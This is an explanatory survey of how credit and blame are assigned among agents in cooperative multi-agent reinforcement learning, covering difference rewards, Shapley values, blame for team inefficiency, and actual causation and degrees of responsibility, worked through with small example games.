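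"Do nothing" is often not a neutral baseline. Keeping a car's wheels straight in a bend, for example, has consequences. A robot that stands idle in a corridor may block its teammates, whereas removing it would let them through. Using idling as the baseline can therefore give a different contribution score for the same work than using removal. Neither baseline necessarily matches the practical question, which may be about replacing the robot with another model.

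COMA averages over the actions the agent might have taken, so the designer doesn't have to choose a default action. But the average is weighted by the agent's own policy, so an agent that reliably takes the same good action gets a score near zero for it. The average is also hard to compute when actions are continuous. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, considers cars that can choose any steering angle within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The average could be estimated by sampling angles, but Huang objects that the critic may have had too little training on some of them to estimate their values accurately.

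Huang instead draws the default at random from the agent's stored past actions, reasoning that the critic should estimate the values of those actions most accurately. In Huang's tests, a single sampled default worked better than an average of several. But as the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, its usual action makes up more of the store. The default is then more likely to match that action, which therefore earns little credit, much as with COMA.

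### Where the missing outcome comes from

Whichever default action is used, the analyst needs a score for a joint action that didn't happen. If the scoring formula is known, as with the rovers, the analyst can calculate the score directly. Otherwise, the analyst can use a simulator, provided it can be restored to the exact moment of the original joint action. Moghaddasi describes how Tumer and Agogino did this for air traffic, running the simulator once more for each agent.

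Random events make the comparison harder. If a forest fire spreads further in the rerun than it did originally, the cause may be the missing firefighter or just the wind. Moghaddasi's simulation, FLARE, saves the state of the random number generator together with the state of the fire, so that both versions use the same random draws. It has eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each has 20 possible actions. For training, FLARE replays one step without an agent's treatment of the fire and credits the agent with the burning that its treatment prevented. (Teams of language models are also open to replay, since the text written so far can serve as the saved state.)

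Without a simulator, the usual substitute is a learned critic. FLARE allows a direct test of whether the differences a critic estimates between actions are right. Moghaddasi compared the credit that four COMA-type critics gave each of an agent's 20 actions with the results of replaying every action to the end of the episode. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Noise in the replays can only inflate the credit measured by replay, so the true exaggeration was probably worse. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although they had each agent's type as an input.

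A critic can predict returns well and still misjudge how two actions compare. An R² of 0.9 is compatible with errors about a third as large as the spread of the returns. In a forest fire, chance affects the return much more than one agent's choice at one step, so those errors can be much larger than the difference between two actions. The data also contain only the outcome of the action that was taken. The critic must estimate the values of the other 19 actions from other moments, using network weights shared by all the actions, and fitting the recorded returns does not determine those values.

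For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, and the results were still too noisy to show which of an agent's actions was best. The test therefore establishes the size of the error in the credit, but not how badly the critics misranked the actions.

In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) learn a model of the reward instead of the long-term value. This is easier because each recorded step supplies a joint action and the reward that followed, and those examples don't change, whereas a critic learns from targets that include its own changing estimates of later values. Like COMA, their method subtracts an average over the agent's policy, but it uses the learned reward model to compute that average.

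They compared the learned reward model and COMA's critic with the correct values in two games on a 10-by-10 grid. In one game the agents spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other they chased a randomly moving prey. One test used situations from the trained team's own play. The other sampled states and joint actions uniformly, so it included many that were rare or absent in that play. In the chase game, the reward model's errors stayed low in both tests as the number of agents increased. In the landmark game, its errors on the uniform sample grew with the number of agents. COMA's critic generally had larger errors, and in the landmark game they grew with the number of agents even on the team's own play. So a learned reward model reduces the problem of untried actions but doesn't remove it.

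Castellini and colleagues also added errors to the rewards used for the baseline. Errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low did little damage to the difference rewards, since they tended to cancel. Removing some of the rewards did more damage. This matters for untried actions because a network's errors about them may well all go in the same direction.

Showing that a baseline adds no bias to the expected policy gradient doesn't show that the resulting scores measure each agent's contribution. Castellini and colleagues prove that their baseline adds no bias, even when a learned reward model computes it. Huang proves a similar result and also claims that the baseline accurately quantifies each agent's contribution. But the proof works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current action. In the both-needed game, a baseline of 1,000 would also leave the expected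 update unchanged, and each agent would score −996 for earning the full reward.

### Teammates who react

The comparisons so far change only the current step. In longer tasks, teammates may react to the changed action, and the analyst has to decide whether to count their reactions as part of the agent's contribution.

Suppose robot A opens a gate, and robot B drives through it and collects a parcel worth 10. If A had left the gate shut, B would have gone the long way round and collected another parcel worth 7. How much did A contribute by opening the gate?

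- If the analyst replays only the step at which the gate opened, A's credit is 0, because no reward arrived at that step in either case.
- If B repeats its recorded movements, it drives into the shut gate and collects nothing. A's credit is 10.
- If B follows its policy and reacts to the shut gate, the team still gets 7. A's credit is 3.

Moghaddasi uses one-step replay to train agents and replay with reacting teammates to grade critics. One-step credit works for training because the learning algorithm also counts an agent's later rewards, so a crew that walks towards a fire receives credit when it starts fighting the fire. The gate is a harder case because the later reward comes from B's action. Q is the expected return when every agent follows its policy after the current step, so an accurate COMA critic would include B's detour. COMA holds fixed only the actions that teammates take at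 the same moment as A.

*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, another early paper on wonderful life utility, treats it as a crucial strength that one can compute the utility without knowing how the system behaves. The analyst needs only the full record and the scoring function, and sets some entries to fixed values before scoring the altered record. This takes little computation, but the altered record may describe something that couldn't have happened, such as a robot driving through a gate that nobody opened.

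Letting B react gives the best estimate of what the team would have lost, but it makes A's score depend on how well B can adapt. If B didn't know the long way round, opening the gate would have been worth 10. Teaching B that route would cut A's contribution to 3, even if A behaved the same way.

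## Shapley values and blame scores: replacing every group of agents

Difference rewards keep the teammates' actions fixed, so both agents scored zero in the either-suffices game. The *Shapley value* also varies which teammates are included, averaging the amount an agent adds to every possible group of them, from no teammates to all of them.

### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the reward that group S obtains when all the other agents are missing, and let v be zero when nobody is present. With n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

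φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is agent i's *marginal contribution* to S. The first is a weight. If the agents arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that agent i finds exactly the members of S already there. With three agents, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single teammate and 1/3 for joining both.

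Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. It is the only rule for dividing v that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' scores add up to the full team's reward.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every group have the same score.
- **Nullity:** an agent that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- **Linearity:** if the team's reward is the sum of two rewards, each agent's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

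### Indispensable and redundant agents can score the same

With two agents, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when it joins the other agent.

| Game | Agent 1 adds on its own | Agent 1 adds to agent 2 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 | 3, 1 |
| Both-needed | 0 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| Either-suffices | 4 | 0 | 2, 2 |

The scores now always add up to 4, and neither agent gets zero for a reward that it could have secured by itself. But the scores no longer distinguish the last two games. An operator who switches off one agent loses the whole reward in the both-needed game and nothing in the either-suffices game, yet each agent scores 2 in both. The two middle columns show the difference between the games, but it disappears when they are averaged.

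The Shapley value divides each of the subset terms introduced earlier equally among the members of its subset. In the both-needed game, each agent gets half of the pair's 4, which is 2. In the either-suffices game, each gets its own 4 plus half of the pair's −4, which is also 2. The data could not determine how to divide a term, and the convention of dividing it equally comes from symmetry.

The loss of information grows quickly with team size. Ten agents can form 1,023 non-empty groups, each with its own reward, and the Shapley value reduces those rewards to ten numbers. Computing it exactly requires the reward of every group, so anyone who has done so could look up the team's reward without a particular agent.

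### What is a group of trained agents worth?

Textbook examples start with v. An analyst with a team of trained agents has to construct it, and different constructions give different scores.

When an agent is missing from a group, most simulators still require an action for it. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, consider having the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or take the actions of a randomly chosen teammate who is present.

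The Shapley values depend on how the substitute behaves. If it acts with probability one half, two substitutes earn an average of 1 in the both-needed game and 3 in the either-suffices game. Each agent's Shapley value then falls from 2 to 1.5 in the first game and from 2 to 0.5 in the second. The values now differ between the games, and they add up to the team's gain over a pair of random agents instead of its whole reward.

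Replacing an agent with a copy of a teammate tests whether the two had different policies. If all the agents run the same network without taking an index number as input, they have the same policy. A contribution of about zero would then mean only that the agents are interchangeable, and the team might still badly need that many of them.

When an agent is removed, the remaining teammates can keep the policies they learned in the full team or learn to do without it. Suppose robot A takes parcels off a shelf and robot B carries them to a van, and together they earn 10. With their present policies, neither earns anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 5. With retraining, A could do both jobs slowly and earn 6 alone, but B would still earn nothing because it can't reach the shelf. The values are then 8 for A and 2 for B. The choice therefore determines whether the scores describe the team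 as it is or what its members could become.

**The choice of groups.** Exact values for n agents require the rewards of 2ⁿ groups, each averaged over many episodes if the environment is random. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sample:

1. Draw a random group that contains agent i, and run an episode with it.
2. Run another episode with the same group minus agent i.
3. Subtract the second reward from the first.
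4. Repeat this M times and average the differences.

This takes two episodes per sample for each agent, so 1,000 samples for each of ten agents require 20,000 episodes. Heuillet and colleagues conclude from tests in two families of cooperative games that the method successfully estimates contributions. But they warn that it can't explain a single episode or a particular action, because it averages over episodes that differ in other ways too.

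The score also depends on how the analyst samples the groups. To get the Shapley weights, the analyst draws a random arrival order and takes everyone who comes before agent i. Drawing every group with equal probability estimates the *Banzhaf index* instead. In a team of ten, an agent joins an empty group one time in 10 under the Shapley weights but one time in 512 under equal weights, so the Banzhaf index gives agents much less credit for doing well alone.

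### Shapley scores from a learned critic

Running extra episodes at every training step would be far too slow, so *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains one network per agent to estimate marginal contributions directly. Each network takes the state, the agent's own action and the actions of a randomly drawn group, with zeros in place of all other agents' actions. The agent's score is the average output over the sampled groups. Training fits the sum of all agents' scores to the team reward plus γ times the next step's sum.

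The fit pushes the scores towards efficiency but does not compare a network's output with what a smaller group would have earned. As in VDN, the levels of the individual scores are therefore arbitrary, and the scores may violate symmetry and nullity even if they add up perfectly. The theory behind the method also assumes that two separate groups earn at least as much together as their separate earnings combined. The either-suffices game breaks this assumption, since each agent earns 4 alone and the pair also earns only 4.

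To check the scores, Wang and colleagues used a game in which three predators chase a randomly moving prey. Over 1,000 sampled moments, a predator's score had a correlation of 0.32 with the inverse of its distance from the prey. The correlation was 0.13 for COMA and 0.05 or less for three other methods. They take this to show that the credit is fair. However, a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and a predator can be close to the prey without contributing much. The team reward depends on the distance of the nearest predator, so a second predator right beside the first adds very little until one of them makes the catch.

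Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that Shapley Q-value assumes agents act one after another, which is often unrealistic. They train a single critic on the team reward. For each sample, they replace some teammates' actions with a default and record the critic's estimate, then replace agent i's action too and record the new estimate. The drop in the estimate is agent i's marginal contribution to the teammates whose actions were not replaced.

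Their default is a vector of zeros, which they chose for convenience. If actions are coded in the usual way, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for every other, a vector of zeros doesn't represent any action. The critic's training data would never have included one, and a sample may contain several. Moghaddasi's critics, discussed in the previous section, gave very inaccurate estimates for single changes to real actions, so estimates for whole groups of impossible actions need checking against a simulator.

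Li and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft battles. With eight units on each side, it won 90% of battles on average, and the next-best method won 80%. Against nine enemies, it won 20%, the next-best method won 5%, and the others won none. But when each side also had one very powerful unit, it won 60% and QMIX won 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that this battle required less cooperation because every agent mainly had to learn to attack the powerful unit first.

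With eight agents, any one agent could join 128 different groups, and the method samples five of them per step. Li and colleagues chose five after finding that four samples were enough for good results in one battle. This tested how well the team learns with noisy scores, so the scores could still be far from the true Shapley values.

### Blame as the distance from the best possible team

Contribution scores start from what the team achieved. After a poor result, an investigator may care more about what it failed to achieve. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define a team's *inefficiency* as

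Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ)

where πᵇ is the team's actual joint policy, π* is the best possible joint policy and J is the expected discounted return. For a group S, they define Δ(S) as the amount the return would rise if the members of S switched to their best policies while everyone else carried on as before. Replacing a group here means improving it, whereas earlier it meant removing it. The calculation requires a model of the environment, the agents' policies and a separate optimisation for each group.

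They compare several ways of turning these amounts into blame for individual agents:

- *Marginal contribution* blames agent i for Δ({i}), the improvement it could have made alone.
- The *Shapley value* uses the formula above with Δ in place of v.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages the same differences with equal weights.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, divides each Δ(S) equally among the members of S who matter, and averages over all non-empty groups. An agent matters, or is *pivotal*, if improving it as well would raise the return for at least one group.

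The three small games show how these differ. Suppose both agents idle, so the team earns nothing when it could have earned 4. Each cell lists agent 1's blame, then agent 2's.

| Game | Marginal contribution | Shapley and Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.67, 1 |
| Both-needed | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Either-suffices | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are always equal when there are only two agents. Marginal contribution assigns no blame in the both-needed game, because neither agent could have helped alone, and assigns blame totalling twice the loss in the either-suffices game. Average participation distinguishes the two games, but leaves two thirds of the loss in the both-needed game unassigned.

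### Four reasonable properties that no score can combine

A blame score may also influence behaviour if designers use it to decide which policies to keep. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a property called *performance monotonicity*. If an agent changes its policy while its teammates keep theirs, and the team does at least as well as before, the agent's blame must not go up. They prove that no method can satisfy this property along with efficiency, symmetry and nullity (which they call invariance).

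The proof needs only one small game. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the team receives the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

1. At first both agents choose 0. The team gets 0 and could have had 2. Either agent could have secured the 2 by switching to action 2, so their positions are identical. By symmetry and efficiency, each receives a blame of 1.
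2. Agent 1 switches to action 1, and the team's reward rises to 0.9. Performance monotonicity now requires agent 1's blame to be at most 1.
3. The team still falls 1.1 short. Agent 2 can no longer do anything about it, because every entry in the middle row is 0.9, and improving agent 2 adds nothing to an improved agent 1 either. By nullity, its blame is zero.
4. By efficiency, agent 1 must then carry the whole 1.1, which is more than 1.

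Agent 1 made the team better off but also removed its teammate's chance to correct the outcome. It had shared the blame for a large shortfall, and now it bears all the blame for a smaller one.

The Shapley value satisfies efficiency, so it raises agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1. Marginal contribution reduces agent 1's blame from 2 to 1.1, but it initially assigns a total of 4 for a loss of 2. Average participation weakens both properties. The total blame it assigns is the average of Δ(S) over all non-empty groups, which cannot exceed the inefficiency. It guarantees monotonicity only while the same agents remain pivotal, though in this game it still reduces agent 1's blame, from 1 to about 0.73.

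### The gridworld: blamed for helping

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a gridworld of 64 cells, where two agents control one vehicle. Agent A₁ steers, and agent A₂ can override it. An override makes the vehicle take the best move but carries a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for crossing a cell is 0.01 for ordinary cells and 0.5 for the worst hazards, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A₁ sometimes steers as if hazards had no larger penalty than ordinary cells.

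A₂ plans its overrides using a model of how reliable A₁ is, and the experiment varied the accuracy of this model. When the model is exactly right, A₂ responds optimally to A₁, so a performance-monotonic score should give A₂ its lowest blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so under those two A₂ could have lowered its blame by planning with a wrong model of A₁.

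The formula suggests why. For two agents, A₂'s Shapley blame is

½ Δ({A₂}) + ½ [Δ({A₁, A₂}) − Δ({A₁})]

When A₂ responds optimally, the first term is zero. The second term is half of what the team would still lose if A₁ alone became as good as possible. A₂'s policy would keep overriding even a perfect driver, who needs no instructor, at a penalty of 0.05 each time. A₂ is therefore blamed for interventions that would be wasteful only if A₁ were better. If A₂ overrides slightly less often than it should, that blame may fall by more than the resulting accidents add.

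### The graph: how many agents must change

The second test measured how well the scores work when agents can improve the outcome only by acting together. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph, each choosing the upper or lower level at every step. The team receives +1 if the combined weight of the agents choosing the lower level reaches a threshold, and −1 otherwise. The threshold was 1, 7, 9 or 10, which requires at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. In every version, all four agents always chose the upper level.

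The total blame, as a percentage of the inefficiency, follows from these weights.

| Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues report the same pattern. Marginal contribution assigns too much blame when changing one agent would have been enough, and none when two have to change together. The Banzhaf index assigns too much in the two-agent version. Average participation never assigns too much, but it assigns less as the coordination problem gets harder. Only the Shapley value always accounts for the full loss, so its total doesn't show how many agents had to change.

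The individual scores also require some caution. In the two-agent version, the agent with weight 4 receives 7/12 of the Shapley blame and the agent with weight 1 receives 1/12, although both did the same thing at every step. The scores differ because the heavier agent could have achieved more by changing, and they do not measure which agent is more careless.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that they judge policies only by consequences, and illustrate the problem with a road accident. One driver runs a stop sign and could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The other drives legally but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A score based on consequences puts more blame on the second driver, although a score based on rules would blame the first. Their method also measures expected return over many possible runs, so deciding who caused a particular crash requires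 a causal model of that episode.

### Blame when the policies are only estimated

An investigator who has only recorded play must estimate the agents' policies from it. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley values from deliberately imprecise estimates, treating them as correct. An agent's score typically overstated its blame, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. This is probably because random errors in the estimate of a fairly good policy tend to make the policy look worse than it is, so the Shapley scores add up to more than the actual loss.

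One correction is to assume the best-performing joint policy that is consistent with the data. This keeps the total blame from exceeding the true inefficiency, but an individual agent may still get more blame than it deserves. A stricter correction gives each agent the lowest blame it would have under any plausible joint policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer.

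In the additive game, the data suggest that agent 1 acts 60% of the time, give or take ten percentage points. Each failure to act lowers the team's reward by 3, so the estimated blame is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The agent deserves only 0.9 if it really acts 70% of the time, but 1.5 if it acts half the time. The Blackstone-consistent score is 0.9, which never exceeds what the agent deserves in this range but may be too low. The guarantee against excessive blame depends on the true policies being among those that the investigator considers plausible.

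The total blame shrinks as uncertainty grows, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that agents who escape blame have less reason to improve. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they use a lower bound instead. For each group, the bound uses the worst plausible return if the agent improves and the best plausible return if it does not. This remains safe but reduces the blame further. In the graph environment, it took about 92 seconds to compute, compared with 2 seconds for the uncorrected version.

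Corrected marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the estimates were only slightly uncertain. Corrected average participation stayed closest to its scores under full knowledge, but corrected Shapley values accounted for more of the loss.

### What the scores don't predict

We can't infer from a high Shapley value that more of what the agent is doing would help, or from a value of zero that the agent could stop.

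The relevant proofs concern *feature attribution*, which explains a model's output by giving each input feature a score. SHAP, a popular method, treats the features as players and calculates their Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that, like SHAP, is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when features don't interact, each one's score is the score it would have on its own.

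Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these scores can do no better than guess how the output responds to a small change in a feature. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it. This is a worst-case result, since it requires the inference to be right for every model in the class. But they also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in tests on eight datasets.

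The same problem arises with agents. A robot feeds a packing line, which earns 4 an hour at the robot's present speed and nothing when the robot stops. If the robot is the only agent and the default is to stop, efficiency requires its score to be 4. The score is the same whether running slightly faster would raise output or jam the line, because it compares the present speed only with stopping, not with nearby speeds.

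A score of zero can also mislead. Two robots can each fetch a parcel worth 4, but when both try, they get stuck in the doorway and the team earns nothing. Each robot adds 4 when working alone and lowers the reward by 4 when joining the other, so both have an average contribution, or Shapley value, of zero. Yet removing either one would raise the team's reward from 0 to 4. The nullity axiom guarantees that an agent with no effect scores zero, but agents with large effects may score zero too.

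The formal result applies most directly to agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles or speeds. It assumes that inputs can take more than a few values and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study. Linear models are an exception, as are teams whose reward is a sum of each agent's separate contribution, for the same reason.

Scores from a learned model are also less reliable when two input features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features from a single model can be faithful to that model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. In its example, 20 models differ only in their random seed, and SHAP ranks income as the most important feature in about half of them and another financial measure in the rest. Well-coordinated agents also tend to act together, so an analyst who uses a learned critic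 should retrain it several times before deciding which of two such agents mattered more.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For a team, that means rerunning it with one agent's action changed or that agent removed.

None of this refutes the Shapley value as a way to share out a payment, which is the purpose Heuillet and colleagues describe for it. Its axioms are conditions for a fair division and don't require it to predict behaviour. If two companies each own one of the robots, it is reasonable to split the fee equally in the both-needed game and in the either-suffices game. That split doesn't show whether one robot would be enough, which a customer can test by running the job with one.

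## Responsibility for one episode: causal models

Shapley values and blame for expected inefficiency describe a team's average over many runs. After an accident, an investigator usually has one run to explain. If a load reached the van damaged, a robot with an excellent average may still have damaged it. The investigator has to establish *actual causation*, meaning which actions caused the outcome in that run.

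### The but-for test and its repair

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. When both agents act in the either-suffices game, neither action passes the test, even though together they produced the reward.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the analyst change other facts before applying it. If agent 2 had idled in the either-suffices game, the reward would have depended on agent 1, so agent 1's action counts as a cause. Agent 2's action counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

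Without some restriction, this would make far too many things causes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the restriction with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle. It would look like one if we supposed that Suzy didn't throw, since the bottle's fate would then depend on Billy. Halpern and Pearl rule it out by requiring that the outcome still happen when the analyst restores any fact about the path from the suspected cause to the outcome, such as the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

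This works only if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. An investigator has to use the cruder kind of model if the log records that two robots pushed a pallet but not whose push tipped it over.

Chockler and Halpern then make causation a matter of degree. An action's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the action. If the action isn't a cause, its degree is zero. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before the outcome depends on any one vote for the winner, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

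The outcome has to be a yes-or-no event. In the additive game, the answer therefore depends on which event the investigator asks about.

| Outcome to explain, when both agents act | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both-needed game: the reward was 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-suffices game: the reward was 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Additive game: the reward was 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive game: the reward was at least 3 | 1 | 0 |
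| Additive game: the reward was above zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Unlike Shapley values, these degrees of responsibility distinguish the both-needed game from the either-suffices game. They don't add up to a fixed total, so they are no use for dividing a payment. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure.

The measure also fits how people assign responsibility. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgements of individual members better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each member's count was.

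### Teammates who react

A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each possible next state, whereas a but-for test needs to know which state would have followed. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore rewrite the Dec-POMDP as a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of earlier variables and its own noise term:

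Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Here S is the state, A the joint action and U the noise. Similar equations determine each agent's observations, its *information state* (whatever its policy uses from its history) and its action. All the randomness is in the noise terms, so their values together determine exactly one run. To find what a different action would have led to, the analyst does the following.

1. Find the noise values behind the recorded run.
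2. Replace the equation for one agent's action with the alternative action.
3. Solve the equations again with the same noise.

The teammates keep their policies, so they react to the change. Triantafyllou and colleagues use two poisoning stories to show that the older tests can give wrong results because of such reactions.

In one story, an assassin has two chances to poison a guest's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the guest dies. Changing the first action alone wouldn't save the guest, because the assassin would then use his second chance. The but-for test therefore requires changing both actions, which makes his inaction at the second chance part of the cause of death. This is absurd, since he held back only because the water was already poisoned.

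In the other story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the guest's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. This is a problem for a later version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. With the poison held in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the guest, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had moved the antidote, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

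Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that starts from a smallest set of action changes that would have averted the outcome. For each change, if the agent would still have had the same information at that moment, the original action is part of the cause. Otherwise, the change is only a background condition, or *contingency*. Under this definition, the cause is the assassin's first poisoning in one story and his choice of the wine in the other, and the bodyguard causes nothing in either.

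To measure responsibility, they first adapt Chockler and Halpern's formula. They divide the number of an agent's actions in a cause by the total number of changes, contingencies included, and take the highest result over all causes. But this gives the assassin of the first story a degree of 1/2 and an assassin who would never have tried again a degree of 1, though being ready to try again shouldn't halve responsibility. Their own version therefore leaves an agent's contingencies out of that agent's total. It also averages over all causes instead of taking the highest result.

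After averaging, the scores no longer distinguish the two games, and Shapley values don't either. The both-needed game has two causes, one for each agent, so with equal weights each agent's average score is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The either-suffices game has one cause containing both actions, and each agent again gets 1/2.

### Who lost the card game?

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In each round the players see a prize card and play one card each, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. One team consisted of two agents with simple fixed policies, and the researchers looked for the causes of its failures to win.

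One five-round game ended 0–0 because every player matched every prize. Even this simple game had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. The first agent could have won by playing a 1 or a 2 in the opening round instead of its 5, with no other intervention. The second agent could have helped by playing a lower card in that round, but only if a later action changed too. If we take the highest result over all causes, the first agent's degree of responsibility is 1 and the second's is 1/2. If we instead average over all 19 combinations with equal weights and leave out each agent's own contingencies, the order reverses, with degrees of about 0.32 for the first agent and 0.61 for the second.

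Across 250 games, the older definitions often disagreed with the new one. In most of the six-round games, at least two of the team's 12 actions counted as causes under the later Halpern-Pearl definition but as contingencies under the new one. Under the but-for test, at least three did. In the worst cases, correcting this changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on how they were calculated. The choice of definition therefore matters, but these results can't show that the new definition is right, since they count violations of requirements that Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced themselves.

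The experiments also assumed that the analyst knew every policy and noise value. They tried every possible set of up to four changes, which becomes very slow. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces this exhaustive search with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on branches that have looked promising so far. To build each branch, the search chooses a time step, then an agent, then an alternative action. Once a set of changes averts the outcome, the search skips every larger set that contains it, because a cause must be minimal.

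Exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps for one ten-round game of Euchre, while the new method needed at most 420,000 to find the exact degrees of responsibility. For Spades, the figures were 6.2 billion and 350,000. But these savings apply when the analyst knows the noise values. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer those values from the record, some errors remained that more computation could not remove.

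### Effects that pass through other agents

An investigator may also want to know how an action had its effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), from the same group, introduces a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen set of agents, and gives results on when this quantity is identifiable. It suggests, as a natural next step, a formula that would divide an action's effect among all the agents and later environment states.

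The gate example shows why such a division isn't straightforward. The team got a reward of 10 with the gate open and would have got 7 with it shut, because robot B would have gone the long way round. Shutting the gate would therefore have lowered the reward by 3, but it isn't obvious how much of that effect passes through B.

- Shut the gate and have B repeat its recorded movements. The reward falls from 10 to 0. Now let B react, and the reward rises to 7. The effect through B is +7.
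- Leave the gate open and have B drive as though it were shut. The reward falls from 10 to 7. Shutting the gate now makes no further difference. The effect through B is −3.

Both calculations are correct, and the parts of each add up to −3. They differ only in which change is made first. One could average the two orders, as the Shapley value does, and credit B's reaction with +2. That would be a convention for dividing the effect, since nothing about the run makes either order the right one.

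### The probabilities do not fix what would have happened

Finding the noise values is the hardest part of any of these calculations. The record often doesn't determine them, and even knowing all the transition probabilities may not be enough.

Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly. We know that fast trips damage 60% of loads and slow trips damage 30%, and that speed doesn't depend on the load. Today the robot drove fast and the load arrived damaged. Would a slow trip have damaged it too?

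| How the damage comes about | Chance that a slow trip would have damaged this load |
|---|---|
| Loads differ in fragility. The most fragile 30% break at either speed, and the next 30% only at high speed. | 1/2 |
| Damage is pure luck, with an independent draw for each speed. | 3/10 |
| 60% of loads are brittle and break only on fast trips. Another 30% are frozen and thaw only on slow trips. | 0 |

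All three mechanisms give damage rates of 60% on fast trips and 30% on slow ones. More trips wouldn't distinguish them, because nobody observes the same trip at both speeds. The chance that the robot's speed was a but-for cause of the damage is 1/2 under the first mechanism, 7/10 under the second and 1 under the third. Whatever the mechanism, this chance is at least 1/2, because at most 30% of all loads could be damaged at both speeds, which is half of the 60% damaged on fast trips.

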